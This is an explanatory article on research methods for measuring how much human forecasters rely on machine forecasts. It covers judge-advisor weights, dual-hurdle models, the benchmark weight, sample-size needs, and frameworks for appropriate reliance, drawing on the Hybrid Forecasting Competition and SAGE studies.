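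HFC's two main time-series models were slightly more accurate than the average person. As a result, the mean scores in the charts arm (0.051) and the model arm (0.039) could be nearly equal either because people ignored the model or because many of them copied it.

Better accuracy also doesn't show that anyone relied on the machine. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a person and a machine answer a yes/no question separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers applied it to existing data, including answers from HFC forecasters who had seen no model, so the machine did not change anyone's answer. Across six datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to geopolitical forecasting, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer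 human answers.

To detect reliance, a researcher should compare how close people's forecasts are to the machine's in each arm. If people who see the machine's forecast end up closer to it than people who don't, they are relying on it. She can make this comparison before any question resolves. Abeliuk and colleagues compared arms this way because SAGE had not recorded what people thought before they saw the forecast, and they estimated that people gave the machine little weight. Their simulations also suggest why more reliance would not have helped much overall. SAGE had many good models and many bad ones, and extra trust improved accuracy when the model was good but reduced it when the model was bad.

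People could have gained a lot by relying selectively on SAGE's best model. The correlation across questions between its scores and those of the best human-only pool was just 0.3, so the two often did well on different questions. Someone who knew when to switch between them would have beaten both. But forecasters who failed to see when to trust the model were failing at a very hard task. Benjamin and colleagues had trouble with it even with the results in front of them. Late in the trial, they trained a program to spot the questions where a model would beat the pool. Given one such question and one where the pool did better, the program would have correctly identified which was which about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

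### Faults to avoid

HFC's control group used a different site from the other groups, so a difference between it and the model arm could come from the layout, the charts, the training or the machine forecasts. This design made sense for IARPA, which wanted to know whether whole systems could beat the older human-only method. A study of reliance should put everyone on one site and vary only whether they see the machine forecast. In Abeliuk and colleagues' comparison, both groups used SAGE and saw the same charts, but only one saw the model's forecasts.

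Even that comparison measures only what the forecast adds to the chart. ARIMA uses only the data in the chart, so someone who extends the line by eye may end up near the model's forecast without seeing it. A small difference between the groups therefore does not prove that people ignored the forecast. With a language model, the equivalent is to give both groups the articles the model was given. If only one group gets them, the comparison also measures the effect of the articles.

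Random assignment makes the arms similar at the start, but if people choose their own questions, those who answer a particular question may still differ between arms. For example, someone who has to make five forecasts a week might choose questions that come with a machine forecast because they take less work, an option that people in the charts arm don't have. Standardizing the scores adjusts for how hard the questions are, but not for who chose to answer them. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the questions. They can also randomize whether the forecast appears for each person and each question, so that the same person answers some questions with the forecast and others without it. However, people may learn from the forecasts they see and apply this to the questions where the forecast is hidden.

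HFC paid people mainly for staying. Someone who took part for 30 weeks at $20 a week earned $600, while the top accuracy prize was $200, available at the midpoint and again at the end. Benjamin and colleagues say the program's rules put retention ahead of accuracy and limited what they could add. Such a scheme gives people little reason to think hard about whether the machine is right. To save time, they may either copy its forecast or ignore it, and it is hard to guess which is more common. Dietvorst and colleagues took a better approach by basing their bonus on forecast error, though such a bonus takes longer to pay out when the answers are months away.

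The recruiting firm also removed people during the season if their written reasons were poor. This keeps out people who are not trying, but it may also have removed those who relied most on the machine, because someone who copies its forecast has little to write. The model arm was the smallest of the three on SAGE, though chance could explain that. It is safer to screen people before they see any machine forecasts and to keep everyone in the analysis after that.

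Finally, a machine forecast may arrive after people have made up their minds. In the first trial, software faults left some forecasts missing or out of date, and Beger and Ward say it is difficult to reconstruct what users saw at any given time. In the second, people had to use three of their five weekly forecasts to update earlier ones where possible, so they had often recorded an opinion before they saw a new machine forecast. The platform should log which forecast was on the screen each time someone answered.

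Berger and colleagues describe studies in which people answer first, then see the machine's answer and revise their own. This procedure is meant to reduce both blind copying and blind rejection, and it gives researchers the before-and-after forecasts that SAGE lacked. But people may be more reluctant to change an answer they have already given, and many analysts will see the machine's forecast from the start. Researchers can test whether the order matters by randomly choosing half of the people who see the forecast to answer first, and showing the other half the forecast immediately. If both halves end up equally close to the machine's forecast, answering first probably did not change how much people relied on it.

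## Measuring how much weight people give the machine

The most direct way to measure reliance is to ask someone for a forecast, show her the machine's, and immediately ask again. The two answers give her weight on the machine:

weight on the machine = (final − own) / (machine − own)

Going from 30 to 36 percent after seeing a machine forecast of 60 percent gives a weight of 6/30, or 0.2.

Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system, in which the forecaster is the judge and the advisor can be a person or a machine. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average weight in these experiments at 0.2 to 0.3, so on average people stay much closer to their own first answer than to the advice.

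Asking people which advisor they prefer doesn't measure how much weight they give its advice. In two studies with geopolitical questions, participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that these preferences had no effect on how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with them.

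### Where the formula breaks down

The formula works well when the two forecasts are far apart and nothing else happens between the two answers. Otherwise it can produce strange numbers.

| Own | Machine | Final | Weight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 36% | 0.2 | Moved a fifth of the way |
| 30% | 60% | 24% | −0.2 | Moved away from the machine |
| 30% | 60% | 66% | 1.2 | Went past the machine |
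| 59% | 60% | 62% | 3 | Barely changed her mind |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | Undefined | Already agreed with the machine |

The weight of 3 is the most troublesome, because a few numbers like that can swamp an average. Dropping every case where the forecasts nearly agree would fix the arithmetic, but it would also remove all the questions on which the machine backed the forecaster up. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, criticize ratio formulas for measurement problems and recommend estimating the weight with a regression. In its simplest form, the regression finds one weight for a whole set of answers:

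weight = sum of (gap × move) / sum of (gap²)

The gap is the machine's forecast minus the person's initial forecast, and the move is the person's final forecast minus their initial one. The forecasters in the first and fourth rows of the table have ratios of 0.2 and 3, so their average ratio of 1.6 is close to neither. The regression gives (30 × 6 + 1 × 3) / (30² + 1²), or about 0.2, because the forecaster with a one-point gap has almost no effect on the result. Rebholz and colleagues' full version of the regression also lets the weight differ between people and between questions.

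The same formula works for questions with several answer options if the researcher adds up the sizes of the gaps and the moves separately across the options. Suppose a forecaster gives three options 50, 30 and 20 percent, the machine gives them 20, 30 and 50, and she ends at 44, 30 and 26. Her moves total 12 points and the gaps total 60, so her weight is again 0.2.

Researchers often count moves away from the machine as a weight of 0, and weights above 1 as 1. This biases the average upward when people mostly ignore the machine. Suppose the people in a group ignore it completely but never type exactly the same number twice, so that half of them get a weight of −0.2 and half get 0.2. The true average is 0, but truncation raises it to 0.1, which would wrongly suggest that the group relied on the machine. Moves away can also be deliberate. A forecaster who sees that the model has missed yesterday's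 coup may become more confident that it is wrong.

If hours or days pass between the two answers, news can also change people's forecasts. To correct for this, a second group answers twice without seeing any machine forecast. Suppose people in this group move from 30 to 33 percent. Then only 3 of the 6 points in the earlier forecaster's move from 30 to 36 are attributed to the machine, and her weight is (36 − 33) / (60 − 33), or 0.11 instead of 0.2.

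For rare events, the measured weight also depends on the scale. Someone who goes from 2 to 5 percent after seeing a machine forecast of 10 percent has covered 38 percent of the distance in percentage points but 56 percent in log odds. On the log odds scale, going from 1 to 2 percent is a much bigger step than going from 50 to 51. Either scale is defensible, but a researcher should choose one before looking at the data.

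### Whether people moved, and how far

An average weight of 0.2 could mean that everyone moved a fifth of the way toward the machine's forecast, or that one person in five copied it and everyone else ignored it. The difference would matter to a manager worried about blind copying.

In practice, weights tend to pile up at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein's dual-hurdle model, which the 2022 poster with Budescu sets out, therefore splits the response into two stages. First, the forecaster declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. Only if she compromises does she reach the second stage and choose how far to move. One regression predicts the probabilities of the three choices, and another predicts the weight among people who compromise. The average weight is then

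P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among those who compromise

Suppose half of the forecasters decline, 10 percent adopt and 40 percent compromise with an average weight of 0.4. The overall average is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.26. The researcher then adds an explanation of how the model works. Adopters fall to 2 percent and compromisers rise to 60 percent, still with an average weight of 0.4. The overall average is again 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.26. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the explanation had no effect, even though it nearly eliminated copying and led many more people to compromise.

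Splitting the stages has also changed the conclusions drawn from real data. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed an earlier experiment where people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. The whole effect came from the first stage, since people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright, but those who compromised moved no further toward it. In their own data on geopolitical forecasts, the model showed a first-stage preference for algorithmic advice on questions with long time horizons, which their original analysis had not detected.

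They describe the first stage as low effort and the second as high effort. This is plausible for someone who ignores the machine thirty times in a row, but we can't infer it from the weights alone. A forecaster who studies the model's output for ten minutes and decides to keep her forecast also has a weight of 0.

The share of people in each group varies widely across studies. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. Researchers should therefore estimate the shares for their own forecasters rather than use those from earlier studies.

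The distance between the forecasts also affects the two stages differently. Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had people estimate distances between European capitals and found that they gave advice less weight when it was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. They were much more likely to keep their estimate unchanged when the advice was close. Rounding would add to this effect in forecasting, because someone at 58 percent who wants to give a machine forecast of 60 percent a weight of 0.2 has to type 58.4, and few people will be that precise.

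A machine forecast can influence people even when they give it a weight of 0. Advice close to a person's own estimate can make them more confident in that estimate, which Schultze and colleagues discuss as a use of advice in its own right. An analyst would then write the same probability but defend it harder. To detect this, a researcher has to ask about confidence before and after showing the machine forecast.

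### When nobody recorded a first forecast

Because SAGE recorded no first forecasts, Abeliuk and colleagues used other people's forecasts as a stand-in. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the forecasts of people who saw only the historical chart for a question, within a particular window of time. These show roughly what the exposed group would have said without the machine.
2. Assume that each exposed person's forecast is a weighted average, y = a·x + (1 − a)·m. Here x is the forecast she would have made unaided, m is the machine's forecast, and a is the weight on her own opinion. The weight on the machine is 1 − a.
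3. Assume that the unaided forecasts follow a bell curve with the chart group's mean μ and variance σ². The exposed group's forecasts should then have a mean of aμ + (1 − a)m and a variance of a²σ².
4. For each question and window, find the value of a that makes the exposed group's actual forecasts most likely.

Suppose the chart group averages 40 percent, the machine forecast is 60 percent and the exposed group averages 43 percent. The exposed group has moved 3 points across a 20-point gap, so its weight on the machine is 0.15 and a is 0.85. Its forecasts should also be closer together, because everyone in the group has moved toward the same number. If the chart group's standard deviation is 20 points, the exposed group's should be 0.85 × 20, or 17.

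The windows keep news from distorting the comparison, since both groups forecast at about the same time. Each window lasted a week or a quarter of the question's life, whichever was longer. Questions stayed open for 53 days on average, so a typical window lasted about 13 days. Abeliuk and colleagues tried two other rules for the window length and reached the same conclusions.

They also reduced each question with several options to the probability of the correct option against all the others. This makes the fitting easier, but the researcher has to wait for the question to resolve. A researcher who wanted estimates sooner could choose one option in advance and use its probability instead.

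Estimates for a single window are very rough. Abeliuk and colleagues kept any window with at least four forecasts from each group. Given how widely forecasts varied in their data, the difference between two averages of four forecasts has a standard error of about 18 points, six times the shift in the example above. Researchers can use the method to learn something useful from hundreds of windows together, but almost nothing from one question in one week.

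A more serious worry is that the chart group may not be a fair stand-in for the exposed group. If the exposed group would have averaged 43 percent anyway, the weight of 0.15 in the example doesn't reflect any reliance on the machine. Abeliuk and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, which should make the groups comparable on average. But their data appear to come from HFC's 2018 trial, since they studied unpaid volunteers over about seven months and their example question is about the Korean won on 29 June 2018. Beger and Ward report an unexplained gap in accuracy between that trial's two volunteer arms, which suggests that the groups may have differed from the start. Abeliuk and colleagues fit separate priors for more and less skilled forecasters, which should remove some of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

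Himmelstein (2023) gives a method for estimating individuals' missing first forecasts. The method requires everyone to give unaided first forecasts on some of the questions. A statistical model estimates how people's answers to those questions predict their answers to the rest, and then fills in the missing first forecasts. The uncertainty in each filled-in forecast carries through to the estimated weight. This version of the dual-hurdle model also works with untruncated weights, so it can accommodate people who move away from the machine's forecast or past it. It is an attractive compromise for a new study because the researcher can leave some questions in a realistic form, with the machine's forecast visible from the start, and still learn something about each person.

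### What the SAGE forecasters did

The average value of a was 0.86, so people gave the model a weight of about 0.14. This is lower than the usual 0.2 to 0.3 in judge-advisor experiments, but SAGE had no arm that offered human advice, so the difference is not evidence that people discount machines more than they discount each other. The 0.14 also covers only what the model added to the chart.

The spread of the forecasts supports a similar figure. The average variance was 0.073 without the machine forecast and 0.052 with it. According to step 3, the second variance divided by the first should equal a², so a is √(0.052/0.073), or about 0.84. This is close to the fitted value of 0.86, but it is not an independent check because the fitting already used the spread as well as the mean.

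The variances also hint at whether people moved partway to the machine's forecast or copied it. If everyone moves 14 percent of the way, the variance falls to 0.86², or 74 percent of its original value. If a random 14 percent of people copy the machine and the rest ignore it, the variance falls only to 86 percent. It falls even less if the machine is far from the average person, because the copiers then form a separate cluster. The actual figure was 71 percent, which looks more like many people making small adjustments than a few people copying. This is only a hint, because copying would reduce the variance further if the people with the most extreme forecasts were the ones who copied.

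Abeliuk and colleagues ran regressions on 526 estimated values of a to find out what the weight depended on. Skilled forecasters, the better half on the questions without machine forecasts, put a weight of about 0.85 on their own opinion, compared with 0.93 for the less skilled half. The better forecasters therefore gave the machine roughly twice as much weight, 0.15 against 0.07.

These two figures seem to apply to cases where the machine did not confirm the group's existing opinion, because of how the regression codes agreement. When the machine did confirm it, the weight on the machine was about 0.06 higher for everyone, or about 0.21 for skilled forecasters and 0.13 for less skilled ones. This increase also explains how the overall average of a can be 0.86, below the 0.89 midpoint of 0.85 and 0.93.

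Here, a machine forecast "confirms" people's opinion if it favors the same answer with at least as much confidence. If people lean 60 percent toward yes, a machine forecast of 75 percent confirms their opinion, but one of 55 percent does not, even though it is closer. So people moved more readily when the machine's forecast was further in the direction they already leaned. Abeliuk and colleagues read this as confirmation bias.

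This result may be circular. In their list of variables, Abeliuk and colleagues say they compared the machine's forecast with the average of the *exposed* group, which had already seen it. Suppose people would have said 40 percent unaided and the machine says 60. If they move only to 43, they still lean toward no, and the machine counts as disagreeing with them. If they move to 55, they now lean toward yes, and the same machine forecast counts as confirming their opinion. Large moves toward the machine would then create some of the agreement that is supposed to explain them. Abeliuk and colleagues may have meant to write the chart group, and people gave the machine so little weight that such reversals would be uncommon. Still, the chart group's average would be a safer comparison in any repeat of the analysis.

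Distance mattered about as much as agreement. People gave the machine's forecast about 0.06 more weight when it was one standard deviation further from the chart group's. This fits Schultze and colleagues' finding that people tend to ignore advice close to their own estimate, but there is no sign of their other finding, that very distant advice also loses influence. Perhaps a chart model's forecasts are seldom far enough from what people expect for that to happen.

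Abeliuk and colleagues also tested whether people gave the machine more weight where it was more helpful, meaning that it beat a larger share of the chart group. Skilled forecasters clearly did. A one-standard-deviation increase in helpfulness went with 0.046 more weight among them and 0.015 more among the less skilled, though chance could easily explain the smaller increase. The evidence that skilled people are better at this is suggestive at most, because the gap between the coefficients is 0.031 and its standard error, going by the published standard errors, is around 0.018. These results also don't show whether the weights people chose were the right ones.

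Together, these factors explain less than a fifth of the variation in a. Some of the rest is surely noise from windows with few forecasts, but the regression may also omit much of what determines reliance.

### Errors to watch for in the published paper

Researchers who want to cite or reuse this study should know that the text has several inconsistencies:

- **The variances.** Abeliuk and colleagues attach the 0.073 to the exposed group and the 0.052 to the chart group, but they describe the change as a decrease. The labels must be the wrong way round. Taken literally, they would make a about 1.18, as if people had on average moved away from the machine.
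- **Reputation.** The coefficient on the machine's reputation is about −0.02. In the results section, reputation is the model's average Brier score on resolved questions, so a higher number is worse, and the coefficient would mean that people relied *more* on a model with a bad record. In the methods section it is the negative of that average, so a higher number is better. Only the second definition fits their conclusion that people gave the model less weight after it had done badly.
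- **Difficulty.** The regression table and the results section both have people giving the machine slightly less weight on harder questions. In the discussion, Abeliuk and colleagues write that people took the machine's advice when the task was difficult. The table is the better guide, though the effect is small and only marginally significant in one of the two regressions that include it.
- **Skill and helpfulness.** The text puts skilled forecasters at approximately four times as good as others at sensing when the machine would help. The coefficients in the table, 0.046 and 0.015, make it three.
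- **The fitting formula.** If the exposed group's variance is a²σ², the formula for the likelihood has to divide by a higher power of a than the one in print. This is probably just a typing error. But software that used the printed version would overestimate a, and so underestimate reliance, which is worth knowing before copying it.

The figure of 526 counts estimates of a, not people or questions. Estimates from neighboring windows on the same question share news and often the same forecasters, so they provide less evidence than 526 independent observations would.

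### Confidence or distrust?

Abeliuk and colleagues' main reservation about their method is that it cannot distinguish self-confidence from distrust of the machine, because both produce a value of *a* near 1.

Consider two forecasters who each combine their own forecast with the machine's in the statistically sensible way, by giving more weight to whichever they expect to be more accurate. If each expects the two forecasts to have independent errors, the right weight on the machine is

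(expected error of own)² / [(expected error of own)² + (expected error of machine)²]

The first forecaster knows the country well and thinks her forecast is about 5 points off and the machine's about 12. Her weight on the machine is 25 / (25 + 144), or 0.15. The second knows little about the country and thinks her forecast is about 10 points off and the machine's about 24. Her weight is 100 / (100 + 576), which is also 0.15. They give the machine the same weight, but the first thinks both forecasts are fairly good and the second has little faith in either. Evidence that the machine is accurate might change the second forecaster's mind, while the first may need evidence that she is less accurate than she thinks.

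A third forecaster might never have looked at the machine's line on the chart. In the data, she would look like someone who saw the machine's forecast and dismissed it, although she has no opinion of the machine.

The direct method has the same problem. If someone moves from 30 to 36 percent after seeing a machine forecast of 60 percent, a researcher can calculate exactly how much weight she gave it but can't tell why. To separate the possible reasons, the researcher has to collect something besides forecasts.

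The easiest addition is to ask people how confident they are in each forecast. Before showing the machine forecast, the researcher asks each person how far off her own forecast is likely to be, and after showing it, asks the same about the machine's. In the example, these two answers would distinguish the first two forecasters. The questions may prompt people to think about the machine's reliability when they otherwise wouldn't, so it makes sense to ask only a random half of them and check that this half gives the machine forecast as much weight as the other half does.

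Researchers would be able to identify the third forecaster from page views. The platform can log which forecast was on her screen, how long it stayed there, and whether she opened any details about the model. Such a log can prove that someone did not see the forecast, but not that she read it.

Written rationales are more informative but messier. They can show whether a forecaster doubts the machine ("The model can't know about the strike") or trusts their own expertise ("I've followed this central bank for years"). But many people won't mention the machine, and some will invent a respectable reason afterward. Rationales are most useful for understanding unusual cases, such as a forecaster who copies the machine on elections but never on oil prices.

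None of these measures shows what would happen if people trusted the model more. Testing that requires an experiment, such as showing a random half of the participants the model's track record on similar questions. Abeliuk and colleagues similarly suggest telling forecasters how well the model is likely to do. If the participants who see the track record give the model more weight, doubts about the model were making the others rely on it less.

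A researcher can test whether people discount a forecast because it comes from a machine by changing its label. On questions where the model and a crowd of forecasters give the same probability, she can truthfully present the number to some people as a model's forecast and to others as a crowd's. If people adjust much further toward the number when it is labeled as the crowd's, they are discounting the machine because it is a machine. If they adjust equally little under both labels, they more likely prefer their own opinion to anybody else's. Earlier results conflict. Abeliuk and colleagues cite research in which people adjusted less toward the same advice when it carried a statistical label, but Himmelstein and Budescu found in their 2023 experiments that the source made no difference on geopolitical questions.

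## Judging whether the reliance was appropriate

People in HFC gave the machine's forecasts a weight of about 0.14. Whether that was too low depends on how accurate those forecasts were compared with people's own, which researchers can only find out after the questions resolve. They can then calculate a benchmark weight, the single weight that would have given people the best average Brier score if applied to every question.

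### Deriving the benchmark weight

Write h for a person's own forecast, m for the machine's and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If she gives the machine a weight of w, her final forecast is h + w(m − h). Her squared error on that question is

[(y − h) − w(m − h)]²

As w increases, the total of these errors over all the questions falls to a minimum and then rises again. At the minimum its slope is zero, which means that

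sum of (m − h)[(y − h) − w(m − h)] = 0

Solving for w gives the benchmark weight, w*:

w* = sum of (m − h)(y − h) / sum of (m − h)²

This is the regression formula for the observed weight, except that it replaces how far the person moved with how far she would have had to move to reach the outcome.

People relied on the machine too much if their weight was above w*, and too little if it was below. Someone who uses the same weight w throughout pays a price that grows with the square of the distance:

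average Brier cost = (w − w*)² × average of (m − h)²

Suppose her forecasts and the machine's are always 20 points apart, w* is 0.5 and she uses a weight of 0.15. The loss of accuracy is 0.35² × 0.2², or about 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale, where a 50% guess on a yes/no question scores 0.25. If the forecasts were 40 points apart, the loss would be four times as large. Researchers should therefore report this loss as well as the weight's distance from w*, because a badly wrong weight does little harm when the two forecasts nearly agree.

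The observed weight also has to come from a formula comparable to the one used for w*. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave one AI advisor a pooled weight of 0.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.70). The ratio measure, with the usual truncation and the smallest gaps excluded, gave 0.41. If w* were 0.5, people would appear to rely on the advisor slightly too much by the first figure and too little by the second. Since w* is a regression weight, the safest comparison is with an observed weight from the same regression.

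### Four questions are not enough

The benchmark weight is very unstable when there are few questions. Here is a set of four:

| Own (h) | Machine (m) | Outcome (y) | (m − h)(y − h) | (m − h)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | | | **0.34** | **0.13** |

The benchmark weight is 0.34/0.13, or 2.6. Taken literally, this means the person should have moved far past the machine's forecast every time, which would have put her at 122 percent on the last question.

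If the first event had not happened, w* would be 1.1, and she should have more or less copied the machine's forecasts. If the last event had not happened either, w* would be −0.46, and she should have moved away from them. The forecasts are the same in all three cases. The first reversal would not have been surprising, since the machine gave that event only a 50 percent chance.

### How many questions a study needs

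Suppose an event has a true chance of 60 percent, the person says 40 percent and the machine says 60. If the event happens, the person scores 0.36 and the machine 0.16, so the machine does better by 0.20. If it does not happen, the scores swap and the machine does worse by 0.20. The machine's expected advantage is

0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.04

The standard deviation is √(0.20² − 0.04²), or about 0.20 per question, five times the advantage itself. With n independent questions, the average advantage has a standard error of about 0.196/√n. For the expected advantage to be two standard errors from zero, the study needs

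n = (2 × 0.196 / 0.04)² ≈ 96

Even then, the study has only about an even chance of detecting the advantage, because the observed advantage is as likely to fall below 0.04 as above it. Raising that chance (the study's power) to 80 percent takes about 190 questions, enough to put the expected advantage 2.8 standard errors from zero.

These figures are for an easy case, with a machine that is exactly right and a person who is 20 points off. If she says 50 percent, she is only 10 points off, so the expected advantage falls to 0.01 and the study needs four times as many questions.

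Fewer questions are enough to show that the machine deserved some weight. In the original example, w* has a true value of 1 and a standard error of about 2.45/√n. With 24 questions the standard error is about 0.5, so 1 is two standard errors above 0. To show that the machine was more accurate than the person, a researcher must show that w* is above 0.5, which takes 96 questions. Even then, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5, so the researcher could conclude that people were wrong to ignore the machine but couldn't tell them exactly how far to move.

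Related questions count for fewer. Five questions about the same war or the same currency may all turn on one event. If questions come in groups of size k, and the machine's advantage has a correlation of c within each group, a rough formula is

effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1)c]

If questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 190 questions provide about as much information as 63 independent ones. HFC's 177 questions with charts would fall short of 190 even if they were all independent, which they presumably weren't.

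Recruiting more people does not solve this problem. If 200 people answer one question, all their scores depend on the same outcome. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. For w*, they should resample whole questions, or whole groups of related questions, because resampling individual forecasts would make the result look far more certain than it is.

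A rigorous study therefore needs many questions that resolve quickly. A researcher who asks a dozen broad questions a year, such as whether a particular government will survive until December, would need almost 16 years to collect 190. HFC had 398 in one season because most of its questions resolved within months and many were open at once.

### A sound decision can turn out badly

Once the outcomes are known, each decision can be graded by its result. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard outcome-graded reliance. It says people should accept an AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. They object that an AI can give the same recommendation on two identical loan applications, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. A bank clerk who followed the advice both times would be graded right once and wrong once, although she had no way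 to tell the cases apart.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats accepting advice as appropriate when people should expect the AI to do better than they would. The definition of appropriate reliance in terms of expected accuracy is strategy-graded. Outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, fits probabilities particularly badly because a forecast of 70 percent is neither correct nor incorrect.

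Whether a person should rely on the machine's forecast depends on what she knows at the time. If she knows only that the machine has usually been more accurate than she has, deferring to it every time may be sound. If she also knows that its data ended last week and that there was a coup yesterday, she should probably ignore its forecast of whether the president will stay in office. Ignoring it could still make her less accurate, because the coup could fail.

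The benchmark weight is less vulnerable to luck than a verdict based on one question, but it still uses hindsight, because nobody could have known a season's w* on the first day. A fairer test of someone's judgment in June would use the w* calculated from questions resolved by then, provided that they could see those results. Early in a season, this test will be weak because a handful of resolved questions can support almost any weight.

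The standard is also unclear when people know little about how the machine works. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then gave a recommendation, either that the person was more likely over 21 or that they were more likely under, and participants could revise their estimates. Some participants learned how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation. Kovach and colleagues point out that for people without this information, there is no unique Bayesian answer to how far they should have revised their estimates, because the answer depends on what they assume about the AI.

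In 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a nearly certain opinion. Under Bayes' rule, if the AI's signal has fixed, moderate reliability, people who start near the middle of the scale should move furthest. If the AI's recommendation triples the odds, someone at 50 percent should go to 75, while someone at 5 percent should go only to about 14. People who were told the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern, and they had less excuse for misjudging how far to trust it. Researchers who want to call people's reliance unsound in a forecasting study should therefore tell them the machine's track record first.

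### The right weight on the wrong questions

People's average weight can equal w* exactly while they follow the machine on the wrong questions. Suppose a forecaster says 40 percent on two questions and the machine says 60 percent on both. The true chance is 60 percent on the first question and 40 percent on the second, so the expected benchmark weight is 0.5. Here are three ways to achieve it:

| What she does | Final forecasts | Average expected Brier cost |
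|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway on both | 50%, 50% | 0.01 |
| Copies the machine on the first, ignores it on the second | 60%, 40% | 0 |
| Ignores it on the first, copies it on the second | 40%, 60% | 0.04 |

The cost is the squared distance from the true chance. A study that compared only average weights would give all three forecasters full marks.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of mistake for decisions where a person must choose between her own answer and the machine's. Suppose the person and the machine disagree on 100 yes/no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The machine is right on 80 percent of the 60 economic questions and 30 percent of the 40 political ones.

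Always following the machine gives 48 + 12 = 60 right answers, and never following it gives 40. Guo and colleagues call the better of these scores, 60, the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is the best score available to someone who decides case by case using all the information. She would follow the machine on economics and her own judgment on politics, for 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. She would therefore follow the machine on 60 of the 100 questions, so the appropriate reliance level is 60 percent.

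Now take a forecaster who follows the machine on a random 40 percent of the questions. She gets 48 right. If she had followed it equally often but chosen the best questions for it, all of them economic, she would have got 64. She loses 76 − 64 = 12 right answers by following the machine too rarely, which is her reliance loss. She loses another 64 − 48 = 16 by following it on the wrong questions, which is her discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 16, to put different studies on one scale.)

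If a manager persuades her to follow the machine on a random 60 percent of the questions instead, her reliance loss disappears. But her discrimination loss rises to 24, so she gets only 52 right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling these people to be more skeptical in general would have achieved little.

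They also reanalyzed a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated whether defendants would be rearrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start. Asking for a first forecast may therefore bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them recognize good advice.

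The framework requires the person's own answer, the machine's answer, her final choice, the outcome and a record of what she could have known about each question. That record is hard to establish in geopolitics. Every question is different, so a program that looks for the best choice on each one will learn the outcomes. In the example above, it would set the benchmark at 100 right answers instead of 76. This would again grade the forecaster's reliance by outcomes, penalizing her for not predicting things she could not have known.

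Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they sort cases into a few groups, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on data they held back. Their main reanalyses use the upper bound, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. In a forecasting study, the groups could be broad categories such as economics and elections, which the researcher should choose before any outcomes are known.

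They leave probability forecasts, where people can move partway toward the machine's forecast, to future work. A simple check is to recalculate a forecaster's scores as if she had applied her own regression weight to every question. If her actual scores are better, she varied her reliance in a useful way. This comparison also needs many questions.

HFC's data suggest that discrimination was the larger problem there too. In simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues, relying more on bad models hurt accuracy somewhat more than relying more on good ones helped, whereas accuracy improved when forecasters were better at judging when the model would help. They concluded that people were right to weight their own opinions heavily unless they had strong reasons to expect the machine to do better.

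That conclusion is plausible, but part of the pattern was inevitable. Abeliuk and colleagues counted a model as good on a question if, once the outcome was known, its forecast scored better than those of more than half of the chart group. People who move toward such a forecast will usually improve their scores. Some of the models counted as "bad" may have been good ones that scored poorly by chance.

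### Measures for yes/no answers

Many experiments on AI advice use questions with a definite answer and ask people to choose one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for them:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where she was right, the AI was wrong, and she kept her answer.

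Each share is out of all the cases with that starting point. Both measures need the person's first answer and the correct answer. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent, so participants switched to the AI's answer 29.6 percent of the time when its advice was right and 28.1 percent of the time when it was wrong. They rarely switched, and they could barely tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

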